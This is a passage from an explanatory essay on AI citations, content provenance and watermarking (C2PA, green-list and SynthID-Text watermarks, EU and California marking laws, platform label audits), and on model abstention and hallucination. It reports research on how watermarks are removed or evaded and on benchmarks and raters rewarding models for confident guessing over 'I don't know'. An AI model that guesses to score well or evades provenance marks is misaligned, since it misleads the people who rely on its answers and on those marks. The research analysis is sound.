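| share of the draft kept (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 |
| usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

PaperTrail significantly lowered trust and usability. The other two differences weren't significant, so people trusted the AI less but kept about as much of its text. People who trusted the AI more tended to edit less when using the ordinary version, but not when using PaperTrail.

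Time seems to be part of the reason. More than half of the participants mentioned time constraints, and some also found the system slow or the screen cluttered. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Even after noticing that a sentence lacks support, someone editing a text about four unfamiliar papers has to find out what the papers say and then write a better sentence.

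The study didn't measure whether the final texts were accurate. The amount of text that people kept is a poor substitute, because correcting one wrong number could improve a text more than rewriting three paragraphs. It is also unclear how much of the loss of trust was justified. In separate tests, the software found 62% of the claims listed in one reference collection and 88% in another, so it could have missed a claim in a paper and left a sound statement in the answer unmatched. The experiment had 26 participants after the researchers excluded another 12, so it could also easily have missed a moderate change in editing.

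### Evidence or decoration

A source works as evidence when its content can change what the reader does. The agency's notice, for example, opens in a few seconds, and the reader can easily check whether the date is Friday. If it is Monday instead, the reader can act on that straight away. A link to a long report may be just as accurate but less useful, because finding the relevant page takes longer than most readers will spend. The NASA participants could find the passage but lacked the time to do much with it.

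A source is decoration when people accept an answer because it has a source, whatever the source contains. This can leave them worse off than having no source. Take the selective user from the earlier example, who gets 79 of 100 questions right with an AI that is right on 74. Suppose citations reassure this user into accepting every answer they don't check. If they check one answer in ten, chosen at random, and checking corrects half of the errors among those answers, they correct 1.3 errors on average and end up with about 75 right. They would have to check 38% of the answers to get back to 79.

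Sources can sometimes help people who don't open them. This seems to have happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a list of links reminds people that an answer needs support. But the links in that experiment were good, and the benefit may not carry over to systems whose citations often fail to support the claim.

Developers could test whether users rely on what the cited pages say by replacing some citations with pages that contradict the answer. If users accept those answers just as often, the citations are not informing their decisions. Ding and colleagues ran a similar test with random citations, but they asked people how much they trusted the answers, not what they would do with them.

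## Can AI-made content be marked, and do the labels inform people?

Content marking records who or what made a piece of content, unlike a citation in an AI answer, which points to the page behind a claim. Marking is useful when a picture, video or text circulates without any sign of the tool that produced it. A developer can attach a signed record to the file or hide a signal, called a watermark, in the content. Platforms can use either one to decide which posts get a visible label. Public debate often groups these methods together as "AI watermarking", as Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues point out in *AI Watermarking* (2026), but they work differently and fail in different ways.

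### Signed records

The main standard for signed records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls them Content Credentials. Suppose a designer uses an image generator to make a poster announcing the grant deadline. A generator that follows the standard does four things:

1. It writes statements called assertions, for example that an AI model created the image and when.
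2. It computes a hash of the image data, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the data, and adds it as another assertion.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a document called a claim.
4. It signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, calls the assertions, claim and signature together a manifest. If the designer later changes the picture in software that supports the standard, the software can add a new manifest describing the edit.

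A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed these statements and that neither the statements nor the image has changed since, but not that the statements are true. The specification bases trust on the signer's identity, so a viewer has to decide whether to believe the company that holds the key. Even an honest signer can produce a misleading record. If someone points a signing camera at an AI-made picture on a screen, the camera will correctly record that it took a photograph. The signature on the poster would also be valid if the poster gave the wrong deadline.

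Signed metadata is easy to lose because it is stored alongside the image data. A screenshot copies the picture without the record. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that social media platforms also routinely strip metadata when users upload files. A picture without Content Credentials may therefore be a real photograph, an image from a tool that doesn't add them, or a signed picture that has lost its record.

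The standard has a partial remedy called a soft binding. The company keeps a copy of the manifest on a server, and software finds that copy using a watermark in the picture or a fingerprint, a compact description of how the picture looks. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026) provides a benchmark for comparing these methods on images, audio and video. A soft binding works only if the watermark or fingerprint survives editing and the company still has the manifest.

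Image watermarks can be fairly durable. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that Google's SynthID-Image survives more than 99% of common edits, but says no watermark is safe from a determined attacker who knows exactly how it works. *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* (Germani and Spitale, 2026) cites attacks that erased up to 99% of a watermark's signal, and others that put a false watermark on human work.

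### A watermark made of word choices

People usually copy text without its metadata, so developers have looked for ways to mark the words themselves. A language model picks each token partly at random, and software can hide a pattern in those choices. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, describe the best-known way of doing this, which uses a "green list" of favoured tokens:

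1. Before each new token, the software combines a secret key with the preceding text and uses the result to split the vocabulary into green and red tokens.
2. It adds a fixed amount to the logits of the green tokens.
3. The model picks a token as usual, but is now more likely to pick a green one.
4. A detector with the same key later recreates each list and counts the green tokens.

Readers can't see the pattern because the split changes from token to token, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

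If half the vocabulary is green each time, about half the tokens in an unmarked text will be green by chance. The detector measures how far the count is above that level. For a text of *T* tokens, of which *G* are green, with a share γ of the vocabulary on the green list, the test statistic is

*z* = (*G* − γ*T*) ÷ √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

An unmarked text of 200 tokens would contain 100 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, *z* is 30 ÷ 7.1, or about 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high, provided its tokens behave like independent coin tosses. Text that repeats the same phrases breaks this assumption.

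The same share of green tokens is much weaker evidence in a short text. In a 40-token answer, 65% green means 26 tokens, which gives a *z* of only 1.9. About four in a hundred unmarked texts of this length would have at least 26 green tokens by chance.

Paraphrasing also weakens the signal, because the new words are chosen without the key. If a rewrite lowers the green share from 65% to 55%, *z* for 200 tokens drops to 1.4. Getting back to 4.2 would take 1,800 tokens.

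The watermark also requires more than one plausible next token. If the software adds 2 to the green logits, the odds of a green token are multiplied by about 7.4. When green and red tokens are equally likely at first, this raises the chance of a green one to 88%. But if "Friday" is red and starts with a probability of 99.9%, its probability only falls to 99.3%. Short factual answers and computer code contain many tokens that are almost certain, so they carry little of the signal.

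### SynthID-Text

Google has marked text from its Gemini products with SynthID-Text since 2024. Nemecek and colleagues report that in August 2026 Anthropic announced a watermark based on the same method. It applies to all text from Claude models released after 2 August, and users can't turn it off.

SynthID-Text can watermark text without changing the model's probabilities, by using the key only to settle the random choice between tokens. The software draws several candidate tokens from those probabilities and scores each one using the key and the preceding text. It then compares the candidates in a knockout tournament, where the higher score wins each match. The detector recalculates the scores of the tokens in a text and averages them. The average tends to be higher if the text carries the watermark.

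A one-round tournament shows why this needn't change what the model writes on average. Suppose the model gives "Friday" a probability of 70% and "Monday" 30%, and the software draws two candidates. Both are "Friday" 49% of the time, both are "Monday" 9% of the time, and there is one of each 42% of the time. Across many positions and keys, each word wins half of the mixed draws, so "Friday" still appears 49% + 21% = 70% of the time.

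The key affects the outcome only when the two candidates differ, which happens 42% of the time in this example. If the model were 99% certain of "Friday", they would differ only 2% of the time, and the detector would have almost no signal to find.

Google compared nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no difference in user feedback between marked and unmarked text, but nobody outside the company could check the result. Nemecek and colleagues tested Google's published software on two older open-weight models. On ordinary prose, the watermark changed the text no more than changing the random starting point did. On programming problems, the share of correct programs stayed about the same for Gemma-2-9B but fell from 63.8% to 60.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. They then tested a simple detector, setting its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked texts.

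| Detection of marked text | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| prose found, 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| prose found, 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUROC, full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| AUROC, code | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The detector missed most watermarked texts of 200 tokens, and on code it did barely better than chance. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark. The software that Google released also includes a trained detector, which may do better. The settings that Google and Anthropic use in their products could also give different results, but neither company has released what outsiders would need to measure that.

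Suppose a university runs this detector on 1,000 essays of about 400 tokens each, 100 of which are watermarked throughout. The detector would find about 57 of the watermarked essays, miss 43, and wrongly flag nine of the other 900. A flag would therefore be fairly strong evidence of the watermark, but a clean result would give little reassurance that it was absent.

Even a correct flag can mislead because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the watermark shows that the model was involved, not that it wrote the text. If a student writes an essay and asks Claude to tidy up the grammar, the result may carry the watermark. Nemecek and colleagues found few published error rates for such mixed texts.

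A negative watermark test can't show that a person wrote the text, because much AI-written text has no watermark. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer can leave the watermark out, and translation removes an existing one. Each company also uses its own keys and there is no shared detector, so a test for Gemini's watermark can't detect Claude's.

The published version of SynthID-Text carries no information about the user. A company could still trace a text to a customer by giving each customer a different key and checking which key matches. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify anyone, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that no outside test can confirm this.

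### What the law now requires

Companies have had little commercial reason to mark their output. Fábrega and colleagues note that OpenAI reportedly held back a watermark for ChatGPT in 2024, partly because it might have put users off. Laws in the EU and California now require marking:

| From | Where | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU | providers of new generative AI systems mark their output; professional users disclose deepfakes |
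| 2 August 2026 | California | large providers mark images, video and audio and offer a free detection tool |
| 2 December 2026 | EU | providers of systems that were on the market before 2 August mark their output |
| 1 January 2027 | California | large online platforms check content for standard provenance data |
| 1 January 2028 | California | makers of new cameras and other recording devices offer users a hidden mark |

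Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Article 50(4) requires those who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. The 2026 amendment to the Act, which EUR-Lex lists as published on 24 July, gave existing systems until December to comply. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that this extension applies only to the marking duty in Article 50(2), and only to systems already on the market before 2 August.

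In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code with practical steps for meeting these duties. According to Nemecek and colleagues, about 190 organisations had signed it by 2 August, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The code accepts watermarking as one way to mark content and commits signatories to providing detection, but it doesn't set up independent audits or a common detector. The marking duty also covers computer code, though detection barely worked on it in Nemecek and colleagues' experiment.

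California's AI Transparency Act covers generative AI systems with more than a million monthly visitors or users. The California Legislature's amendment, AB 853 (*California AI Transparency Act*), delayed the Act's start from 1 January to 2 August 2026. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) says providers must now put a hidden mark in AI-generated images, video and audio, and offer users a visible one. State authorities can seek civil penalties, but individuals can't sue under the Act. The marking requirement doesn't cover text, so a chatbot's written answer falls under the EU's marking rule but not California's.

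California's later duties address two weaknesses of marking. The rule for platforms deals with marks that nobody reads. The rule for recording devices, also in the California Legislature's *California Assembly Bill 853*, would let people prove where a real photograph came from, instead of relying on every AI tool to mark its fakes.

### What happens to the marks on social media

A mark that only software can read helps ordinary users only if a platform turns it into something they can see. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, tested this on 21 September 2026, seven weeks after the EU rules took effect. They asked ten popular AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down the street. Some tools made only an image or only a video, so the test produced 17 files.

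Nine of the ten tools added metadata identifying the file as AI-generated, and six of those also added Content Credentials that the researchers could verify. The tenth, Luma, added only a visible watermark. All ten are widely used commercial products, so we can learn little from the test about open-weight models that people run themselves.

The researchers then posted the files from empty accounts and checked after 24 hours whether the platform had added an AI label.

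| Platform | Uploads labelled | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 | 82% |
| YouTube (videos only) | 5 of 8 | 63% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 | 59% |
| X | 7 of 17 | 41% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Excluding Luma's two files, which had no machine-readable mark, they labelled 34 of 52, or 65%. Only Gemini's files got a label everywhere. OpenAI's files carried Content Credentials and a SynthID watermark, and TikTok and YouTube both say they read C2PA metadata. But TikTok labelled neither the image nor the video, and YouTube didn't label the video.

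This small test used one prompt, and a different set of tools could change the platforms' ranking. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite an earlier audit from 2026 in which Instagram labelled 14% of uploads and YouTube about half. That audit used different files, so the difference in results doesn't prove that Instagram has improved that much.

Some labels are also hard to find. Instagram and YouTube put certain labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. Few people clicked the sources in Google's summaries, and someone scrolling through videos probably has even less reason to open a description.

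The researchers also downloaded the posts where they could. The platforms had removed most of the original metadata, but Google's and OpenAI's verification tools still recognised their marks. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI labels into the downloaded file. If someone downloads a labelled video from another platform and reposts it elsewhere, a watermark may therefore be the only remaining evidence that it is AI-made, and the new platform may not have the tool to detect it.

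Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 ordinary posts from the four platforms, mostly by searching for words such as "war" and "flood", and examined 500 by hand. Of the posts they identified as deepfakes on sensitive topics, the platforms themselves had labelled only 33%. These deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

They used a broad definition of a deepfake, based on the Commission's July 2026 guidelines, under which a realistic video of an invented person or event can count if it could plausibly be real. They also counted only fakes with visible signs of being fake, so they may have missed the most convincing ones. If those usually come from tools that don't mark their output, the true share with a label is lower than 33%.

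None of this necessarily breaks the law. Article 50 applies to the companies that provide AI tools and the people who use them professionally, and it exempts private individuals. The EU's Digital Services Act mentions prominent labels as one way the largest platforms can reduce risks such as election interference, but doesn't require labels.

### What labels do to belief

The best evidence on how the public reacts to a label comes from a British survey experiment reported in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025). The 3,861 participants came from a random sample of addresses, whereas most such experiments use volunteers. They read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC News page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and the sentence "This report was generated by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence".

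| Measure | Effect of the label | Significant? |
|---|---|---|
| accuracy of the article (5 points) | −0.16 | yes |
| interest in the policy (4 points) | −0.10 | yes |
| support for the policy (5 points) | −0.02 | no |
| concern about misinformation (5 points) | −0.01 | no |

People thought the same article was less accurate when it had the label. The effect was small, about 4% of the scale, and the label didn't change what they thought of the policy.

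Half of the participants had first read a short text explaining that news organisations were starting to use generative AI. The label was less damaging among these participants, although the researchers had expected it to be more so. By my calculation from their estimates, the label lowered perceived accuracy by roughly 0.08 points with the text and 0.24 without it. The survey took place in mid-2024, when many people had heard little about generative AI, so the effect may well be smaller now. The label also named ChatGPT, and some participants may have reacted to that product specifically.

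Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt cite similar, earlier results from Altay and Gilardi (2024), who found that people doubted headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines were true or a person had written them. People apparently assumed that AI had done all the work. But two other studies found that labels had no significant effect on perceived credibility or quality.

The British experiment and most of the others cannot show whether labels make people better at telling true from false, because they lack separate results for accurate and inaccurate content. Studies of warnings and hedges in chatbot answers need the same breakdown.

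Labels can also affect how people judge unlabelled posts. When only some items carry a warning, people tend to find the others more credible, and this "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labelling policy, according to the review in Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues' *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). That finding comes from warnings about disputed content, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite work suggesting that AI labels can also increase belief in misleading AI content that has no label.

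This side effect could cancel the benefit of labels if many deepfakes go unlabelled. Suppose a platform labels 33 of 100 deepfakes, and each label reduces the share of viewers who believe that deepfake by ten percentage points. If the missing label raises the share who believe each of the other 67 by five points, the total amount of false belief stays about the same. Nobody has measured both effects on a real platform, so I wouldn't treat this example as a forecast.

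Wrong labels are another risk, because people may have no other way to tell whether content is AI-made. Mitrevska and colleagues recorded the brain activity and eye movements of 30 people as they looked at real and AI-generated faces, some with a correct label and some with a false one. The measured brain signals didn't clearly differ between real and AI faces, but they did vary with the labels. Faces with a false label produced a stronger signal associated with re-evaluation than faces with no label. The experiment was small and didn't directly measure belief, but it suggests that people may notice a mismatch even if they can't tell whether the face or the label is wrong.

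### Origin and truth

An AI label indicates where content came from, not whether it is true. Germani and Spitale argue that people and policymakers often confuse the two. A leaflet can give the right or wrong dose of a medicine whether AI or a person wrote it.

Whether an AI label is useful as a warning depends on how often AI-made content is false in the reader's feed, which the reader usually doesn't know. In a hypothetical feed of 100 posts, AI tools made 40, of which 10 are false, and people made 60, of which 15 are false. Both kinds are false a quarter of the time, so even perfectly accurate labels wouldn't help a reader decide which posts to believe. A reader who rejected every labeled post would avoid 10 false posts and lose 30 true ones. If 30 of the 40 AI posts were false instead, the same reader would avoid 30 false posts and lose only 10 true ones.

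A yes-or-no label also hides how much AI contributed. Germani and Spitale give the example of a newsroom that uses AI to transcribe interviews, summarise background documents and suggest headlines, while editors check and rewrite everything. Labelling the article "AI-generated" would hide the editors' work, and leaving it unlabelled would hide the use of AI. Germani and Spitale would prefer a short account of how people used AI and what they checked. Readers would learn more from this, but it relies on authors to be honest, and few people scrolling through a feed would stop to read it.

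Sometimes, though, the origin of the content is what matters. If a post presents a photograph of a flooded town as news, the photograph is evidence only if a camera took it there. A reliable AI mark would show that the picture isn't a record of the flood, though the town may still have flooded. The same applies to a recording of a politician's voice. In such cases, a mark can expose a deception that people couldn't detect by looking or listening.

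Someone who asks a chatbot about a grant deadline already knows the answer comes from AI, so a watermark could help only someone else who later receives that answer, for example in an email.

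## When should a model decline to answer, and can it be trained to?

A system that abstains withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, whereas a confidence figure, an explanation or a link accompanies an answer and leaves the user to decide what to do with it. Some of the withheld answers would have been right, so the developer has to decide how much risk of error is acceptable.

### When an answer is worth the risk

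Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *L* points. An answer with a probability *p* of being right has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

If the loss is *L* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*), where 0 ≤ *t* < 1, the expected score is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right is greater than *t*.

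| Threshold *t* | Loss for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

A developer can also decide when the assistant should answer by weighing the harm of a wrong answer against the benefit of a right one. If a wrong deadline does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the assistant should give a date only when that date is more than 90% likely to be right.

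Scoring an abstention as 0 assumes that the user neither gains nor loses anything without the AI's answer, but some users will act on their own guess. If that guess has a probability *h* of being right, and the user's mistakes are as harmful as the AI's, the AI's answer is better whenever *p* > *h*, however harmful a mistake would be. An answer with a 30% chance of being right would help someone whose own guess has a 20% chance. A chatbot usually can't estimate *h* well, so a developer has to choose a threshold for a typical user.

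### Coverage and selective error

Two figures describe a system that abstains. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective error is the share of those answers that are wrong. In the earlier example, the AI gave 40 answers at 95% confidence, 40 at 75% and 20 at 30%, and those figures were perfectly calibrated. Here is what happens at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Selective error | Right answers withheld |
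|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 74 | 26 | 26% | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | 68 | 12 | 15% | 6 |
| 90% | 40% | 38 | 2 | 5% | 36 |

A low selective error means little without the coverage, since a model could reach 0% by answering one easy question and declining the other 99. Which row is best depends on the loss for a wrong answer:

| Loss | Score at 0% | Score at 50% | Score at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
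| 0 | 74 | 68 | 38 |
| 1 | 48 | 56 | 36 |
| 9 | −160 | −40 | 20 |

If the model were miscalibrated and inflated its confidence to 99%, 95% and 90%, as in the earlier example, a threshold of 50% would withhold no answers. A developer who noticed that answers at 90% were mostly wrong could still get the results in the middle row by setting the threshold just above 90%.

### Tests that reward guessing

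In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this rule to explain why models guess rather than abstain. Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so the loss and the threshold are both zero. A guess then has an expected score of *p*, which is higher than the score for abstaining as long as *p* is above zero. For example, a model that picks a random date for a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, compared with zero for "I don't know".

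Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses language models to rate replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help and 5 or 6 for a fair one with some hallucinations. Developers use such scores to help choose training data, methods and finished models. In the example with 100 questions, withholding the model's 20 weakest answers prevents 14 errors but lowers its accuracy from 74% to 68%.

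The paper has a separate explanation for where false statements come from in the first place. Imagine a classifier that has to sort valid statements from random errors, with equal numbers of each. A language model can do this job if software calls a statement valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain level. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − (valid responses ÷ wrong responses) − *δ*

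where *δ* is a measure of miscalibration that is usually small after a model has learned to predict text. A birthday question has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so the middle term is about 0.5%. If the classifier misjudges 10% of the statements, the model must produce errors at least 19.5% of the time, minus *δ*.

A model can learn to tell valid spellings from invalid ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't, so a model can hardly learn one it has seldom or never seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

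This applies to models before post-training. A program that answers from a fixed database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, so Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable.

### How guessing changes the ranking

*Nature* published a later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026. In its new experiments, two small OpenAI models answered the 4,326 short factual questions in SimpleQA, first without special instructions and then after being told to always make their best guess.

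| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, none | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, none | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without instructions, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but made almost four times as many errors. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so o4-mini's earlier lead had come from guessing more often.

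GPT-5-mini was also fairly selective about when to answer. Of the answers it gave without instructions, 43% were right. Guessing raised right answers by 5.8 percentage points and wrong answers by 55.9 points, so if its other answers stayed the same, only about 9% of the extra guesses were right.

A second experiment tested a simple way to reduce errors. The model answers twice, compares its answers, and abstains if they disagree. I calculated the shares in this table from the published scores, so they may be off by a point.

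| Model | Right, no check | Wrong, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would drop it. But if scoring deducts a point for each error, the check improves all four scores. The table doesn't reliably show which model is best, because the researchers used default settings and didn't equalise costs.

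The *Nature* paper proposes stating the scoring rule in the question, for example that "I don't know" earns 75% of a point. The models abstained more when this reward was higher, but not enough. With scoring equivalent to a loss of 3 or 9 points per error, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question.

Some evaluations have started to penalise errors. The paper cites a "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, which subtracts a point for each wrong answer. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% for every question, which is probably too low for questions about medicine doses and too high for brainstorming.

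### How much do the tests explain?

Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing gets the best expected score on such tests, but they do not prove that this reward causes most of the guessing in real models. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that they name both missing knowledge and the reward for answering as causes, but do not separate their effects experimentally. The paper's design compares questions about obscure but real facts with questions that have no answer. The model can retrieve about equally little in both cases, but the honest replies would differ.

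*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) also treats the reward explanation as a hypothesis. It calls for experiments that randomly assign models to different rewards, then measure hallucination, useful coverage and unnecessary abstention on the same questions. Without such an experiment, the comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini shows that a model that guesses can score higher on accuracy, but it doesn't show why o4-mini guessed so often.

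Human raters, as well as benchmarks, may reward models for answering confidently. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. Models trained on their ratings can learn this preference, and new scoring rules on public leaderboards wouldn't remove it. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) treats the benchmark and rater explanations as complementary, which seems reasonable to me.

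*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) raises a more radical objection. It argues that a language model must always generate a continuation and has no internal mechanism for withholding one, so it can only guess, and better rewards won't help. But a model can generate "I don't know" as its continuation. GPT-5-mini declined to answer 63% of the SimpleQA questions, and apparently got few of those right when it had to guess. The architecture evidently allows a model to abstain depending on what it can answer, even if it doesn't guarantee that the model will.

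### Thresholds and training on "I don't know"

The simplest way to make a system abstain is to compute a confidence score by one of the methods described earlier and withhold answers that score below a threshold. This requires no change to the model, but it works only if right and wrong answers tend to get different scores. The two-answer check has only two possible scores, agreement or disagreement, and it misses errors that the model makes both times.

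A developer can instead train the model to decline, starting by having it answer many questions with known answers. Each question then becomes a training example, paired with the answer if the model usually gets it right and with "I don't know" if it usually gets it wrong. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) mentions R-Tuning, which trains models to answer when they are confident and to decline otherwise.

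The training examples have to match what the model being trained can answer. If they contain correct answers to questions it can't answer, the model may learn to make claims it has no basis for. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues in which training on new information at first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it.

Training on examples of this kind also fixes the threshold for abstaining. If the developer writes "I don't know" wherever the model is right less than half the time, the model learns a threshold of about 50%, whatever the user is asking about. Reinforcement learning with a fixed penalty for errors also fixes the threshold. As with confidence figures, it can reward only the abstentions that the model produces.

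Kalai and colleagues prefer what they call behavioural calibration, in which the model answers only when its chance of being right is above the threshold stated in the prompt. Researchers can test this without asking for a confidence figure by giving the model the same questions with several thresholds and comparing the shares of right and wrong answers. By this standard, the four models in the *Nature* experiment were still overconfident at the higher thresholds.

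### Conformal methods

A threshold chosen by trial and error comes with no promise about future questions. Conformal methods set it so that the error rate has a provable limit. The *Nature* paper cites a version for abstention by Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues (2024). The general procedure is as follows:

1. The developer collects *n* questions with known answers and records the model's confidence in each answer and whether it was right.
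2. The developer chooses *α*, the highest acceptable chance of a wrong answer.
3. For each possible threshold, software counts *W*, the number of wrong answers the model would have given.
4. The software picks the lowest threshold for which (*W* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is no greater than *α*.

If the system answers the 80 questions with the highest confidence out of the 100 from before, it gets 12 wrong, and (12 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1) is 12.9%. If it answers only the top 40, it gets two wrong, and (2 + 1) ÷ (100 + 1) is 3.0%. The system therefore answers 40 questions if the developer sets *α* at 10%, and 80 if the developer sets *α* at 13%.

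The extra 1 assumes the worst case for the next question, that the model would answer it wrongly. If that question comes from the same source as the other 100, it is equally likely to be any of the 101, so its chance of getting a wrong answer is at most the share of wrong answers among all 101, which the software has kept below *α*.

This limit covers wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. If a system answers 80 of 100 questions and gets 12 wrong, the errors are 12% of all questions but 15% of the answers users see. Limiting the second rate, the selective error, requires a different calculation.

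For long answers, conformal methods can remove doubtful claims and leave the rest. Take the grant description from earlier, where the assistant was 95% confident about the deadline, 75% about the maximum award and 30% about who may apply. To decide what to remove, the developer does the following:

1. The developer collects *n* answers, splits them into claims, gets a confidence figure for each claim, and has someone mark it true or false.
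2. For each answer, software records the highest confidence attached to any false claim, or zero if every claim is true.
3. It sorts these values from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.
4. In new answers, it removes every claim whose confidence is not above that value.

With 99 answers and *α* at 10%, the software takes the 90th value. If that value is 80%, the grant description keeps the deadline and loses the other two claims.

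The new answer also has a highest-confidence false claim, though nobody knows which one it is. That claim's confidence value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the order, so there is at least a 90% chance that it is no higher than the 90th value. In that case, the software removes every false claim.

These guarantees hold even if the confidence score is bad, but a bad score makes the system less useful. If the score is 74% for every question, a 10% limit on wrong answers would force the model to decline everything. The claim-removal method can also meet its target by deleting the whole answer.

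Both methods assume, as recalibration does, that new questions resemble the old ones. If they don't, the limit no longer applies. The limit also covers only the average across all questions. Suppose 80 of 100 questions are about geography and get four wrong answers, while 20 are about tax and get six. The overall error rate is 10%, but someone who asks only about tax gets a wrong answer to 30% of their questions. An unlucky set of calibration questions can also lead to a threshold that is too low.

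The "known answers" must also be correct. If a language model labels the claims true or false, the guarantee applies to that model's labels, including the wrong ones.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions can't be answered as they stand, even by someone who knows more than the model. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the dog's weight. A confidence threshold may not help, because if the model assumes the same weight every time, it will give the same dose and look certain.

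*AbstentionBench* combines 20 datasets, which cover six situations:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question contains a false assumption
- the answer may have changed since training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- a necessary detail is missing from the background
- it is unclear what the user wants

The researchers also made new questions from standard mathematics and science tests by deleting the information before the final question. They counted a response as an abstention if it declined, expressed uncertainty or pointed out what was wrong with the question. Llama 3.1 8B classified the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

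The main measure was recall, the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained. Across 20 models, recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to near zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Model size made almost no difference, as Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters had similar average recall.

Training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1 with the ordinary chat models they were built from, and found that the reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average. It fell even in mathematics and science, the focus of this training. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and some gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Letting the models reason for longer generally raised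 accuracy but made abstention even worse.

The researchers also tested Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a version after each stage of post-training. Post-training as a whole improved recall, though not on questions with missing background. The last stage, reinforcement learning with a reward for verifiably correct answers, reduced recall. This is what the reward account of Kalai and colleagues would predict, but the evidence comes from a single series of models.

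A carefully written system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) improved abstention. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so these results don't show how often current models fail.

### Signs of doubt that don't reach the answer

In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied why reasoning models fail to abstain. They tested five small open models on mathematics problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a number or leaving an operation undefined. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing.

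Some models made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge. Others kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, often after writing that the problem might lack information.

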